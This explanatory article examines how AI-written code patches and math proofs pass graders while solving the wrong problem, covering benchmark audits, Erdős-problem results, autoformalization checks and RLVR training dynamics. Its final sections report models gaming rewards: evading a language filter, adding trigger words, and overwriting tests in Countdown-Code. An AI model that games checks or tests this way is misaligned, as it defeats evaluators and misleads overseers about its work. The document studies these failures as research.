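The gap includes more than wrong-problem passes, because maintainers also reject patches for poor style or for breaking other code. The relevant category is "core functionality", which covers patches that don't resolve the issue or that contain bugs. METR shows this category's share only in a chart, without figures. Maintainers rejected roughly 60% of passing patches for all reasons combined, so the core-functionality share must be lower, and it would still combine wrong-problem passes with faulty solutions to the right problem. It might also exclude the SymPy patch, which a maintainer could have classified as breaking other code.

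METR reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also had more passing patches with core-functionality faults. It also reports that, with Claude 4 Opus, many tasks that had previously failed the tests failed only on code quality. If that trend has continued, a growing part of the gap comes from code quality rather than from solving the wrong problem.

The conditions could have shifted the results in either direction. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them more lenient. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review.

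The maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches to check for false negatives. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue (3.7%, with an interval of 0.7% to 18.3%). This is far below the rate of faulty tests in OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, but OpenAI had chosen tasks that its model kept failing.

### Where coding benchmarks stand now

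Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Newer benchmarks try to align their tests and task descriptions more closely, in different ways.

A task description can leave little room for misreading if it states every requirement. In one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, the solver must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions specify what the hidden tests will compare and that the new code must be at least 5,000 times faster. But few users write requests in such detail.

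Benchmark developers can also write better tests. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's tasks as original, with handwritten graders that check what the code does rather than how it is written.

The company Cognition asks whether a maintainer would merge the patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks for which maintainers wrote the requests and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A patch that fails any essential criterion, called a blocker, scores zero. Other criteria affect the score but can't reduce it to zero on their own.

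Several of the methods help catch wrong-problem passes. Each task's author tries a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tightens the criteria if it passes. The author also checks that an unusual but valid solution passes. These checks would probably have exposed the flaw in the NodeBB tests, because a patch that still demanded an email address was an obvious one to try.

FrontierCode also runs the solver's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. Lu and colleagues regard this as a check that the solver understood the problem, but it can't catch every misreading. A solver that reads "make the search faster" as "add an option called `fast`" might write a test that looks for the option. That test would fail on the original code, as required, because the option doesn't exist yet.

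A language model adapts the tests to each patch so that they don't reject valid patches over details such as function names. This would help in cases like Pylint's `get_annotation`, but a careless adaptation could remove the requirement along with the name.

Cognition advertises FrontierCode as an 81% improvement over older benchmarks, but its announcement is inconsistent about what the figure measures. In one passage it is the reduction in the false-positive rate compared with *SWE-Bench Pro*, and in another it is the reduction in false positives and false negatives combined. The first would be direct evidence about wrong patches that pass, while the second could come mostly from fewer false negatives.

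Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) adds criteria for thoroughness, which cover unstated requirements that a solver should be able to infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the patch must fix both. Criteria like this target the partial fixes that passed in the PatchDiff study.

Scores are much lower than on version 1.1, especially for models below the top two:

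| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells SWE-2 and cited the model's score on version 1.1 to promote it in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). The score of Cognition's own model fell by more than half on the new version, so the change didn't favour that model. Epoch AI rates version 1.1 "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

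A model can score low on FrontierCode for reasons other than solving the wrong problem. In one task, the solver has to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long message and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The model had understood the request, but the maintainer objected to how it had written the code.

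Maintainers' past decisions are also an imperfect standard. Flipt's maintainers merged the faulty operator along with tests that expected the faulty behavior. When Cognition checked the original fixes behind its new tasks, it often found overlooked edge cases, and one fix contained a security vulnerability. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the code that the project merged.

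## Checking that a formal or open problem says what its author meant

Unless it has a bug, a proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, so it never produces a flawed-reasoning pass. It can still produce a wrong-problem pass, as in the misstated Goldbach conjecture example.

People who check proofs written in ordinary language run the same risk. The clearest published count of right answers to the wrong problem comes from mathematicians who graded an AI system's solutions to open problems. They found 63 valid solutions, but 50 of those answered a question the problem's author hadn't meant to ask.

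### Three translations of one theorem

By the extreme value theorem, every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact set. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, translate the theorem into Lean in three ways. In each version, *K* is a compact set of real numbers and *f* is a function continuous on *K*.

| Version | Statement | Status |
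|---|---|---|
| A | If *K* is not empty, there is an *x* in *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | The intended theorem |
| B | There is an *x* in *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | False |
| C | If *K* is not empty, then for every *y* in *K* there is an *x* in *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | True but trivial |

Version B is false because the empty set is compact and contains no *x*. Version C differs from A only in the order of two phrases. A requires a single *x* that works for every *y*, while C lets the solver choose a different *x* for each *y*, and *x* = *y* always works. That proof never uses compactness or continuity, so C holds for any function on any set. When a proof doesn't use most of the conditions in its statement, that is a sign that the statement may be wrong.

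Lean accepts all three versions as well-formed, and it accepts proofs of A and C. It would reject any proof of B, but several benchmarks of open conjectures let the solver prove either the statement or its negation. Under those rules, B can also produce a wrong-problem pass, because a solver could give the empty set as a counterexample and get credit for refuting the theorem.

The English sentence omits the condition that the set must be non-empty, so B is the most literal translation of the three. Mathematicians leave such conditions unstated because their readers supply them. A translator into Lean has to add them, because a close translation of the text would leave them out.

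Comparing a translation logically with a trusted one doesn't fully solve the problem either. Mohammad and Sheikh define a translation as faithful if Lean can prove it equivalent to the translations that competent mathematicians would accept, meaning that each implies the other. But A and C are both theorems, and any two theorems imply each other, so C is faithful by this definition. In practice, their test gives Lean only simple methods and 30 seconds for each implication, which may be too little to prove the harder theorem from scratch.

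### The Erdős count

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, collects them on erdosproblems.com. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Erdős sometimes worded his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Aletheia's AI verifier, which reads solutions written in ordinary language, judged 212 solutions potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded those by hand.

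| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions the AI verifier judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Solutions left after removing 12 ambiguous cases | 200 |
| Solutions with valid mathematics | 63 |
| Valid solutions to the intended problem | 13 |

The other 50 valid solutions relied on an interpretation of the problem that Erdős didn't intend, which often made it trivial. They are 79% of the 63 valid solutions (95% Wilson interval 68% to 88%).

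Of the 200 gradable solutions that the AI verifier passed, 50 (25%) correctly solved a problem other than the intended one, 137 (68.5%) had fundamental mathematical flaws, and only 13 (6.5%) were valid solutions to the intended problem. The verifier was poor at catching bad reasoning, as AI judges often are. But a verifier that rejected every invalid solution would still have passed the 50, and their share of its passes would have risen from 25% to 79%.

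The grading was somewhat rough because most of the first reviewers weren't specialists in the relevant fields and worked quickly to narrow down the solutions. Only 27 solutions went on to specialists, so the first round must have removed at least 36 of the 63 valid ones. This suggests that non-specialists could recognise many of the unintended interpretations. The rest took much longer to recognise. Feng and colleagues say the most arduous part of the project was the last step, checking whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem.

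Five of the 13 remaining solutions were existing ones that Aletheia found in the literature, and three more were known solutions that it rediscovered. The other five seemed new, but three of them settled only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none would merit a research paper on its own. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that 13 out of 700 is not a proof-success rate, because it mixes new proofs with literature searches and because some of the 700 problems weren't really open.

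### Why so many valid solutions missed the point

The most common cause was a missing convention. Bloom's website explains how it uses certain technical terms, such as "convolution", but the team hadn't given Aletheia those explanations. The convolution of two functions at 6 is found by multiplying their values at pairs of numbers and adding up the products. In additive convolution the pairs add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while in Dirichlet convolution they multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. Both meanings are standard, so a solver that uses the wrong one can correctly answer a different question.

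Other problems had errors in the text. Sometimes the website had miscopied the problem or left something out, and sometimes the mistake was in Erdős's own paper. Feng and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 had each cause. The cause matters to anyone trying to reduce that number, because adding the site's conventions to the prompt is easy, but finding a missing condition in a decades-old paper may take an expert.

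Most of the 50 are literal but unintended readings under the labels used for auditing solutions. In these cases, Aletheia solved the problem exactly as written or used one of several meanings that the prompt allowed, rather than overlooking a word.

The 79% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary benchmarks, for two reasons. First, benchmark authors usually know the answer to their own question, so they have a chance to notice when the wording makes it too easy, and nobody has that check on an open problem. Second, the share of valid solutions that answer the wrong problem is higher when a model rarely solves the intended one. Aletheia solved the intended problem in only 1.9% of its 700 attempts and an unintended one in 7.1%. If a model solved the intended problem in 60% of attempts and an unintended one in the same 7.1%, that share would be about 11%.

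### Erdős-75 and the missing condition

An unintended problem isn't always easy to solve, and it can be hard to spot, as with Erdős-75. It concerns graphs, which are collections of points (vertices) with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour its vertices so that no two joined vertices match. The problem is whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though every large finite part of it contains a large set of vertices with no lines between them.

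Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem published in 2020. A different DeepMind model solved a stronger version that Erdős had also asked about. That model's argument was essentially the same as one in a 1982 paper, and the team tried to work out from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it.

Then outside experts pointed out that the problem on the website was missing a condition Erdős had intended. The graph was supposed to have only ℵ₁ vertices. Without that condition, a solver can use a larger graph, and the model that solved the stronger version used one with 2^ℵ₁ vertices, which is always more than ℵ₁.

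The website had accurately copied a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated the problem, so comparing the site with its source wouldn't have revealed the error. He had stated the problem correctly in the 1982 paper and in another 1995 paper. Someone formalizing an old problem should compare every place where its author stated it.

### Erdős-124 and the two versions

When an author's two statements of a problem differ, it may be impossible to tell which one the author meant. On 30 November 2025, Lean users began discussing a report that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved Erdős-124 in Lean by itself (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

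Lean had already verified the proof, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for two other checks before anyone got excited. Someone familiar with the problem should confirm that the Lean statement was right, and someone should check that the problem hadn't already been solved.

Bloom replied less than three hours later. The proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but Erdős had posed two versions of it. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which Erdős had published alone in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. Bloom compared it in difficulty to a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it before.

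It isn't clear whether this was a wrong-problem pass. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version in the 1997 statement and written it down wrong, but he called this speculation and mentioned some weak evidence against it. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so Erdős and his co-authors may have overlooked it, in which case he could have asked the easier question deliberately. Feng and colleagues are more definite and describe the wording as flawed. METR could ask a project's maintainers what a software task required, but Erdős died in 1996, so no one can ask him which version he meant.

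Bloom dealt with the uncertainty by treating the two versions separately. The easier one had a correct proof, which appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. This approach is more useful than arguing over whether "Erdős-124" is solved, and it doesn't require knowing what Erdős intended. Joseph Myers, another participant, similarly noted that a problem's literal statement can be much easier than the intended one, and that mathematicians can then reword it to keep the idea and rule out the easy argument.

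### Finding two answers to one question

Autoformalization, in which a model translates a problem into a language such as Lean, adds another step at which the meaning can change. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to catch some of these changes without reading the translation. If a problem has only one correct answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the Lean statement must be wrong.

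In one example, some children share 12 candies, each child gets 4, and the problem is to find how many children there are. The translation left out the 4 and required only a number that divides 12. Lean accepted a proof for the correct answer, 3, but it also accepted one for 6.

The team applied the test to 626 competition-style problems with unique answers. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Lean statements, the test flagged 11 problems (1.8%). Three open-weight autoformalizers did worse, with 4.5%, 5.2% and 6.5% flagged. The comparison is approximate because the two experiments generated proofs differently.

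These rates are shares of all the statements the models translated. The share can be much higher among statements that the provers proved. The table combines the results for the three open-weight models, and its last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Problems | Statements with a proved answer | Statements with two proved answers | Flagged share of proved statements |
|---|---|---|---|
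| MATH-500 | 50.8% | 4.7% | 9% |
| AMC 2023 | 38.4% | 4.7% | 12% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 11.7% | 49% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.3% | 12.2% | 60% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.3% | 5.2% | 36% |
| All | 45.8% | 5.4% | 12% |

On the AIME 2025 problems, more than half of the statements that the provers could prove were mistranslations. The provers were small models that usually failed on faithful versions of hard problems but could still prove mistranslations that had made the problems easy, as happened with the Erdős problems. A stronger prover would prove more of the faithful statements, which would lower this share, but it might also find second answers that the small provers missed, which would raise it. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the figures in individual rows are imprecise.

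These rates are all lower bounds on mistranslation, because the test misses a faulty statement when there is no second answer or the prover can't find one. For example, if an autoformalizer turned the tower of twenty-four 24s into a tower of four 24s, the only provable last digit would be 6, and the faulty statement would pass.

The flags are reliable as long as the problem has only one answer. Lin and colleagues showed 225 flagged statements, along with the original problems, to two AI judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. The judges agreed that 187 of the statements were unfaithful and 17 were faithful. After the researchers told them that Lean had accepted proofs of two answers, both judges reversed their verdicts on all 17. Models often give way when challenged, so the reversal proves little, but the proofs had exposed errors that both judges missed.

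The same study is one of the few to measure how often Lean accepts a proof of a wrong final answer. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the formal statements, 0.7% to 1.2% of the answers that Lean accepted were wrong, depending on the prover. Lean checked those proofs correctly, but the statements allowed answers that the original problems didn't.

### Translating false statements

Another check is to give the autoformalizer a false statement and see whether the translation is false too. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematics solutions and used a language model to alter each one to make it invalid. An autoformalizer translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove each translation or its negation. If the prover proves the negation of a correct step's translation, the autoformalizer introduced an error. If the prover proves the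 translation of an invalid step, the autoformalizer removed the error, which the researchers call silent correction.

One step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and contained the number 45, which the researchers changed to 51 to make the step false. The autoformalizer Kimina correctly treated *x* as a real number in the original step but made it a whole number in the altered one. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption was impossible and the false step became provable, much like the Goldbach statement that applied to no numbers.

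All four specialised autoformalizers in the study often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best at preserving correct steps, did it most on the three harder problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that specialised training is responsible, because it rewards statements that a prover can prove. A developer who tests an autoformalizer only on true statements could therefore mistake a bias towards provable statements for accuracy. The bias is especially risky with open problems, since nobody knows whether the intended statement is true, and a proof of an easier version looks like success.

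The method also can't detect a translation that changes the meaning but has the same truth value as the original. Not all of the altered steps were invalid, although AI judges rated 97.8% of them as effective.

Models can also repair a proof while translating it. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made small changes to written proofs, such as replacing 2*x* = 14 with 2*x* = 16 in a solution of 2*x* + 3 = 17. Seven models then translated the proofs into Lean, but often restored the original content instead of translating the change. A translated proof that passes in Lean shows that the Lean statement is true, but the written proof may still contain an error that the model fixed in translation.

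Mohammad and Sheikh report a much higher overall error rate than Lin and colleagues, with one leading autoformalizer changing the meaning of 19.4% of statements. Their source material covers more advanced mathematics, which could explain part of the difference. But the 19.4% is weak evidence because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. According to the abstract, checking whether a statement is well-formed catches 41.2% of mistranslations, while the results table gives 11.4% for that check and 41.2% for a different method.

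### How recent results guard their statements

The most direct safeguard is to fix the final statement before the solver starts and have someone who knows the problem read it. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system for translating research papers into Lean, takes a separate file of target statements along with each paper. It formalized seven theorems covering four Erdős problems, and proved 258 lemmas and theorems in the process. A reader needs to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses, because a mistranslated lemma can make the proof fail but can't change what it proves.

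*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) combines several safeguards in a benchmark of 68 Lean statements based on open Erdős problems. Contributors to Formal Conjectures, a public library of open problems in Lean, had written 50 of them. An autoformalization system drafted the other 18, and Bloom checked each of those against the original problem. When a problem contained several possible questions, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. This reduces the risk of repeating what happened with Erdős-124.

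The benchmark checks proofs with comparator, which requires the statement and every definition it depends on to match the trusted copy. Otherwise a solver could keep the wording and redefine one of its terms to make the conjecture trivially true.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 statements across all attempts, and Bloom wrote an informal explanation of each solution. Reading a solution can also reveal a faulty statement, because a proof that depends on an empty set or an odd definition will stand out. The solution to Erdős-1 shows no sign of such a dependence. Erdős conjectured that if every subset of a set of *n* whole numbers between 1 and *N* has a different sum, then *N* must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model's proof shows that, whatever fraction is chosen, *N* can be smaller than that fraction of 2ⁿ, which refutes the conjecture as mathematicians understand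 it.

Careful review is harder with hundreds of statements. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences that a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean. Such conjectures are easier to translate correctly because they mostly involve simple arithmetic and don't depend on long chains of definitions. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had earlier resolved 44 of them, and human reviewers found no mistranslations among those. Finding no errors in a sample of 44 rules out only mistranslation rates above about 6.6% at 95% confidence.

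Claude Opus 4.8 later resolved 147 of the conjectures, so at least 103 of those weren't covered by that review. Adamczewski didn't check the translations further. He thinks some are probably wrong, and that the wrong ones are probably easier to resolve. When he rechecked the 147 with comparator, it rejected the solutions to five, which the original checker had accepted. The Lean statements of those five conjectures had an unusual defect.

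Even a good Lean statement may capture only one reading of a problem. DeepMind ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 formalized Erdős statements and announced, as quoted in Quanta Magazine, that the agent had resolved nine open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count nine statements from seven problems, and only four of those problems were unambiguously resolved. For two others, the agent settled some of the parts or a variant, and the problems remain open.

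The seventh, Erdős-741, depends on the meaning of "density", which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. As you count higher, this share may settle at one value or keep rising and falling. Exact density exists only if the share settles, while upper and lower density are the highest and lowest levels it keeps approaching. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the first part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open.

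## What happens when these passes are used as a training reward

A wrong-problem pass inflates a model's measured score, which can be corrected later. When the grader supplies the reward in RLVR, the pass also makes the model more likely to produce similar attempts. In some experiments, rewarding undeserved passes did little harm. In others, the model earned near-perfect scores from the grader while producing almost no correct work. Few of these experiments rewarded answers to misread or substituted questions, so their implications for wrong-problem passes mostly have to be inferred from how the training algorithm behaves.

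### How one pass changes the model

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm, scores each attempt against the others in its group by giving it an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the bookshelf problem. Three are sound, one misreads "atlases" as "novels" but still gets 29, and four fail. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. Training therefore reinforces the misreading as much as each sound solution.

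Each pass is reinforced most strongly when the model can't solve the real problem. Suppose the problem is much harder for the model, so that seven of the eight attempts fail and the only pass is the misreading. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the pass gets 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If one of the failures read the problem correctly but made an arithmetic error, training makes that attempt less likely and the misreading more likely. If the misreading had failed too, all eight rewards would have been equal and the group would not have changed the model.

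Some versions of GRPO reduce this effect. Gupta and Joshi note that one of them, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The misreading would then get +0.5 in the mixed group and +0.875 as the only pass, so the gap is smaller but still there.

Groups in which every pass is false occur in practice. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small coding models using tests that accept some wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed a stronger set of tests. The share of groups in which every pass was false must be lower, because the stronger tests also reject some acceptable programs.

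### Why training might tolerate false passes

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning even though the grader never checks the reasoning. Their proof assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, and that the groups of sampled answers are large enough for their averages to be stable.

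For example, suppose 30% of a model's attempts are sound and 90% of those get the right answer, compared with 20% of the unsound ones. The overall pass rate is 41%, so each pass gets about +1.2 and each failure about −0.83. The sound attempts average +1.0, while the unsound ones average −0.43 because only a fifth of them pass. Training therefore makes unsound reasoning less likely overall, even though it rewards each lucky pass.

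The proof treats all unsound attempts as one class. The same algebra applies to a single kind of attempt, such as a misreading. On average, GRPO reinforces a kind of attempt that passes more often than the model's attempts at that problem do overall. It therefore reinforces a misreading when the misreading's collision probability is higher than the pass rate.

Misreadings had a collision probability of 20% in both of the invented problem sets from the section on labelling. If every problem in a set behaves alike, training on the easy set, which had a pass rate of 62%, would make misreadings less common. Training on the hard set, which had a pass rate of 13%, would at first make them more common, and they would decline only once the pass rate rose above 20%. A misreading that always collides, as in the bookshelf problem, never passes less often than average, so the rewards for that problem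 never discourage it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

Their experiments use CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers reported results under lenient, majority and strict rules for combining the verdicts.

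One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@K, the original model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew, which had led other researchers to suspect that RLVR adds no new ability. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a benchmark with many physics problems.

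In a separate training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. On hard questions, correct answers increased faster than the share of them with sound reasoning.

These results all depend on the judge. Taşaltı and colleagues found that AI judges in this role often miss planted errors, so the size of the difference between the two models is uncertain.

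#### Random errors

Other evidence for tolerance of grading errors comes from experiments that flip some of the grader's verdicts at random. In the theory Gupta and Joshi summarise, learning speed depends on J, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.7, so the model should learn at about 70% of the normal speed. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it gets worse.

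Models have learned despite a lot of this noise. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey describes, Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. It reached 76% without the noise. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping individual verdicts did more damage than flipping a whole group's verdicts together. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3 to 5 points, while flipping all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups lowered them by less than 2.

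Training can reinforce a misreading that passes every time, such as reading "atlases" as "novels". Random noise therefore doesn't represent wrong-problem passes well. If a coin toss decided which wrong answers pass, nothing the model did would make a false pass more likely, so there would be no habit to learn.

Grading errors seem to do more harm when they match the model's own mistakes. The survey reports that Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more answers, by an average of 1.5 points with 10% replaced and 9.8 points with all of them replaced. A grader with this answer key rewards the model's usual mistakes and rejects correct work, so it is harsher than a grader that accepts both.

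#### The MBPP experiment

Zhang used a real set of tests to study errors that recur. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. Zhang trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on those tests and another on a stronger set with about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 tasks. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

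The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the stronger tests, but this made little difference to what the models could do. On new tasks, the models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points (one-sided, 95% confidence). Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest gap that would count as harmless.

An audit of all 2,821 false positives from the runs with the original tests found that 47.57% were wrong programs, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The others failed the stronger tests for reasons such as a defective test, an invalid input or a time limit.

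The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow over the 400 steps or in 800-step runs with two other models, although one of the 800-step comparisons was too small to rule out a moderate rise. The models already produced most of the same wrong outputs when Zhang sampled them before training. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had not converged on one trick. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones.

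This is good evidence that ordinary gaps in a test suite don't always ruin training. But both versions gained only about 2 points on the new tasks, so the false positives had little improvement to reduce. A true gap of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The models were also very small, and larger ones trained for longer might find patterns that these did not.

### Why training might amplify them

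In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) got much worse results when they made a grader's errors predictable. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and altered a perfect grader in controlled ways. With the unaltered grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

Random errors and predictable false negatives mostly slowed training. One grader rejected every answer written in English. Qwen avoided rejection by switching to Chinese, and OLMo did so by inserting repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make mistakes.

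Gupta and Joshi found that predictable false positives did lasting damage. A normal run reached 86% accuracy. When the grader accepted answers close to the correct one, nearly every attempt was passing by about step 50, and the model stopped improving because rewards barely differed between attempts. When the grader accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct solutions and levelled off at 64%. When the word was "python", the model wrote code-like text, made up an output for it, and ended at 0.6%.

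To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that attempts containing it would get from a perfect grader. A negative value means that the trigger tends to come with wrong answers. A common trigger with a negative value led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers faded if their value was negative, but if it was positive they could spread along with the correct work they accompanied.

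If the perfect grader also checked which question the solver had answered, a misread attempt would always be marked wrong, so a misreading would never have a positive value. By analogy with the trigger words, rare misreadings should fade and common ones are dangerous. The analogy is loose because the trigger words passed on every problem, whereas a misreading passes only when the misread question has the same answer as the real one.

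The grader's error rate before training didn't predict how well the model did. In one test, the researchers narrowed the range of wrong answers that the grader accepted to values on one side of the correct one. The grader made fewer errors at the start, but the model did worse, probably because the reward pushed its answers consistently too high or too low.

Using the perfect grader for one step in ten prevented most of the harm in runs that would have levelled off. Runs that would have collapsed needed it every other step. Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

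#### Habits from earlier training

A model can also pick up a tendency to cheat before RLVR begins. Gupta and Joshi describe Countdown-Code, a test environment by Khalifa and colleagues in which a model can earn the reward by overwriting the tests. Khalifa's team first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated in this way. During RLVR, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models that had not seen the examples, two learned to cheat, and their real performance levelled off.

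The figures are too small to compare the two groups reliably, but they show that a rare behavior can become dominant in some models and not in others. Both models that collapsed were from the Qwen family, while Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all.

#### Flawed passes that help at first

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied right answers reached by guessing or skipping steps. An AI judge found flaws in 20% to 40% of correct attempts by three models before RLVR. The team then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a final-answer checker. The model got more answers right as training went on, but the flawed share of those answers stayed at about 30%. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, reported steady improvement, though the two teams used different models and judges.

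When Ding and colleagues treated flawed passes as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually did better on AIME 2024. They infer that rewarding flawed passes helps a model that can't yet produce sound solutions but holds it back later.

Their method, FAPO, is designed to keep the early benefit. A sound pass gets a reward of +1, a flawed pass 0, and a failure −1. In the group with three sound passes, one flawed pass and four failures, the flawed pass now gets an advantage of only +0.13, while each sound pass gets +1.21. Once sound passes outnumber failures, a flawed pass gets a negative advantage. Models trained with FAPO produced fewer flawed solutions and scored higher on two AIME sets and a science benchmark.

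FAPO makes no difference when only one attempt passes and that pass is flawed. A reward of 0 against seven rewards of −1 still gives an advantage of +2.65, because GRPO calculates advantage only from how the attempts' rewards compare. FAPO deliberately allows this, which makes some sense for a solution that skips steps on the way to the right answer. It is harder to defend for a misreading, which may contain no step towards solving the intended question. FAPO's detector also checks for invalid steps, so it might not flag a misreading whose steps are all valid.

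### Errors that pass on many problems

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether the difference between these results could depend on how many problems share an error. They trained a tiny model on the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct product and one planted wrong answer. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, while in others several or all of the problems shared one. The number of errors the grader could make was the same in every run.

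At the start of training, planted answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. When each problem had its own planted answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one planted answer, the share after training averaged 16%, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so the rise from 13% could be chance. With a higher learning rate, which changes the model more at each step, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

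This happens because one set of parameters handles every problem. If the grader accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on all of them, and if the grader rejects it, training makes it less likely on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model to confirm this, the effect of sharing disappeared.

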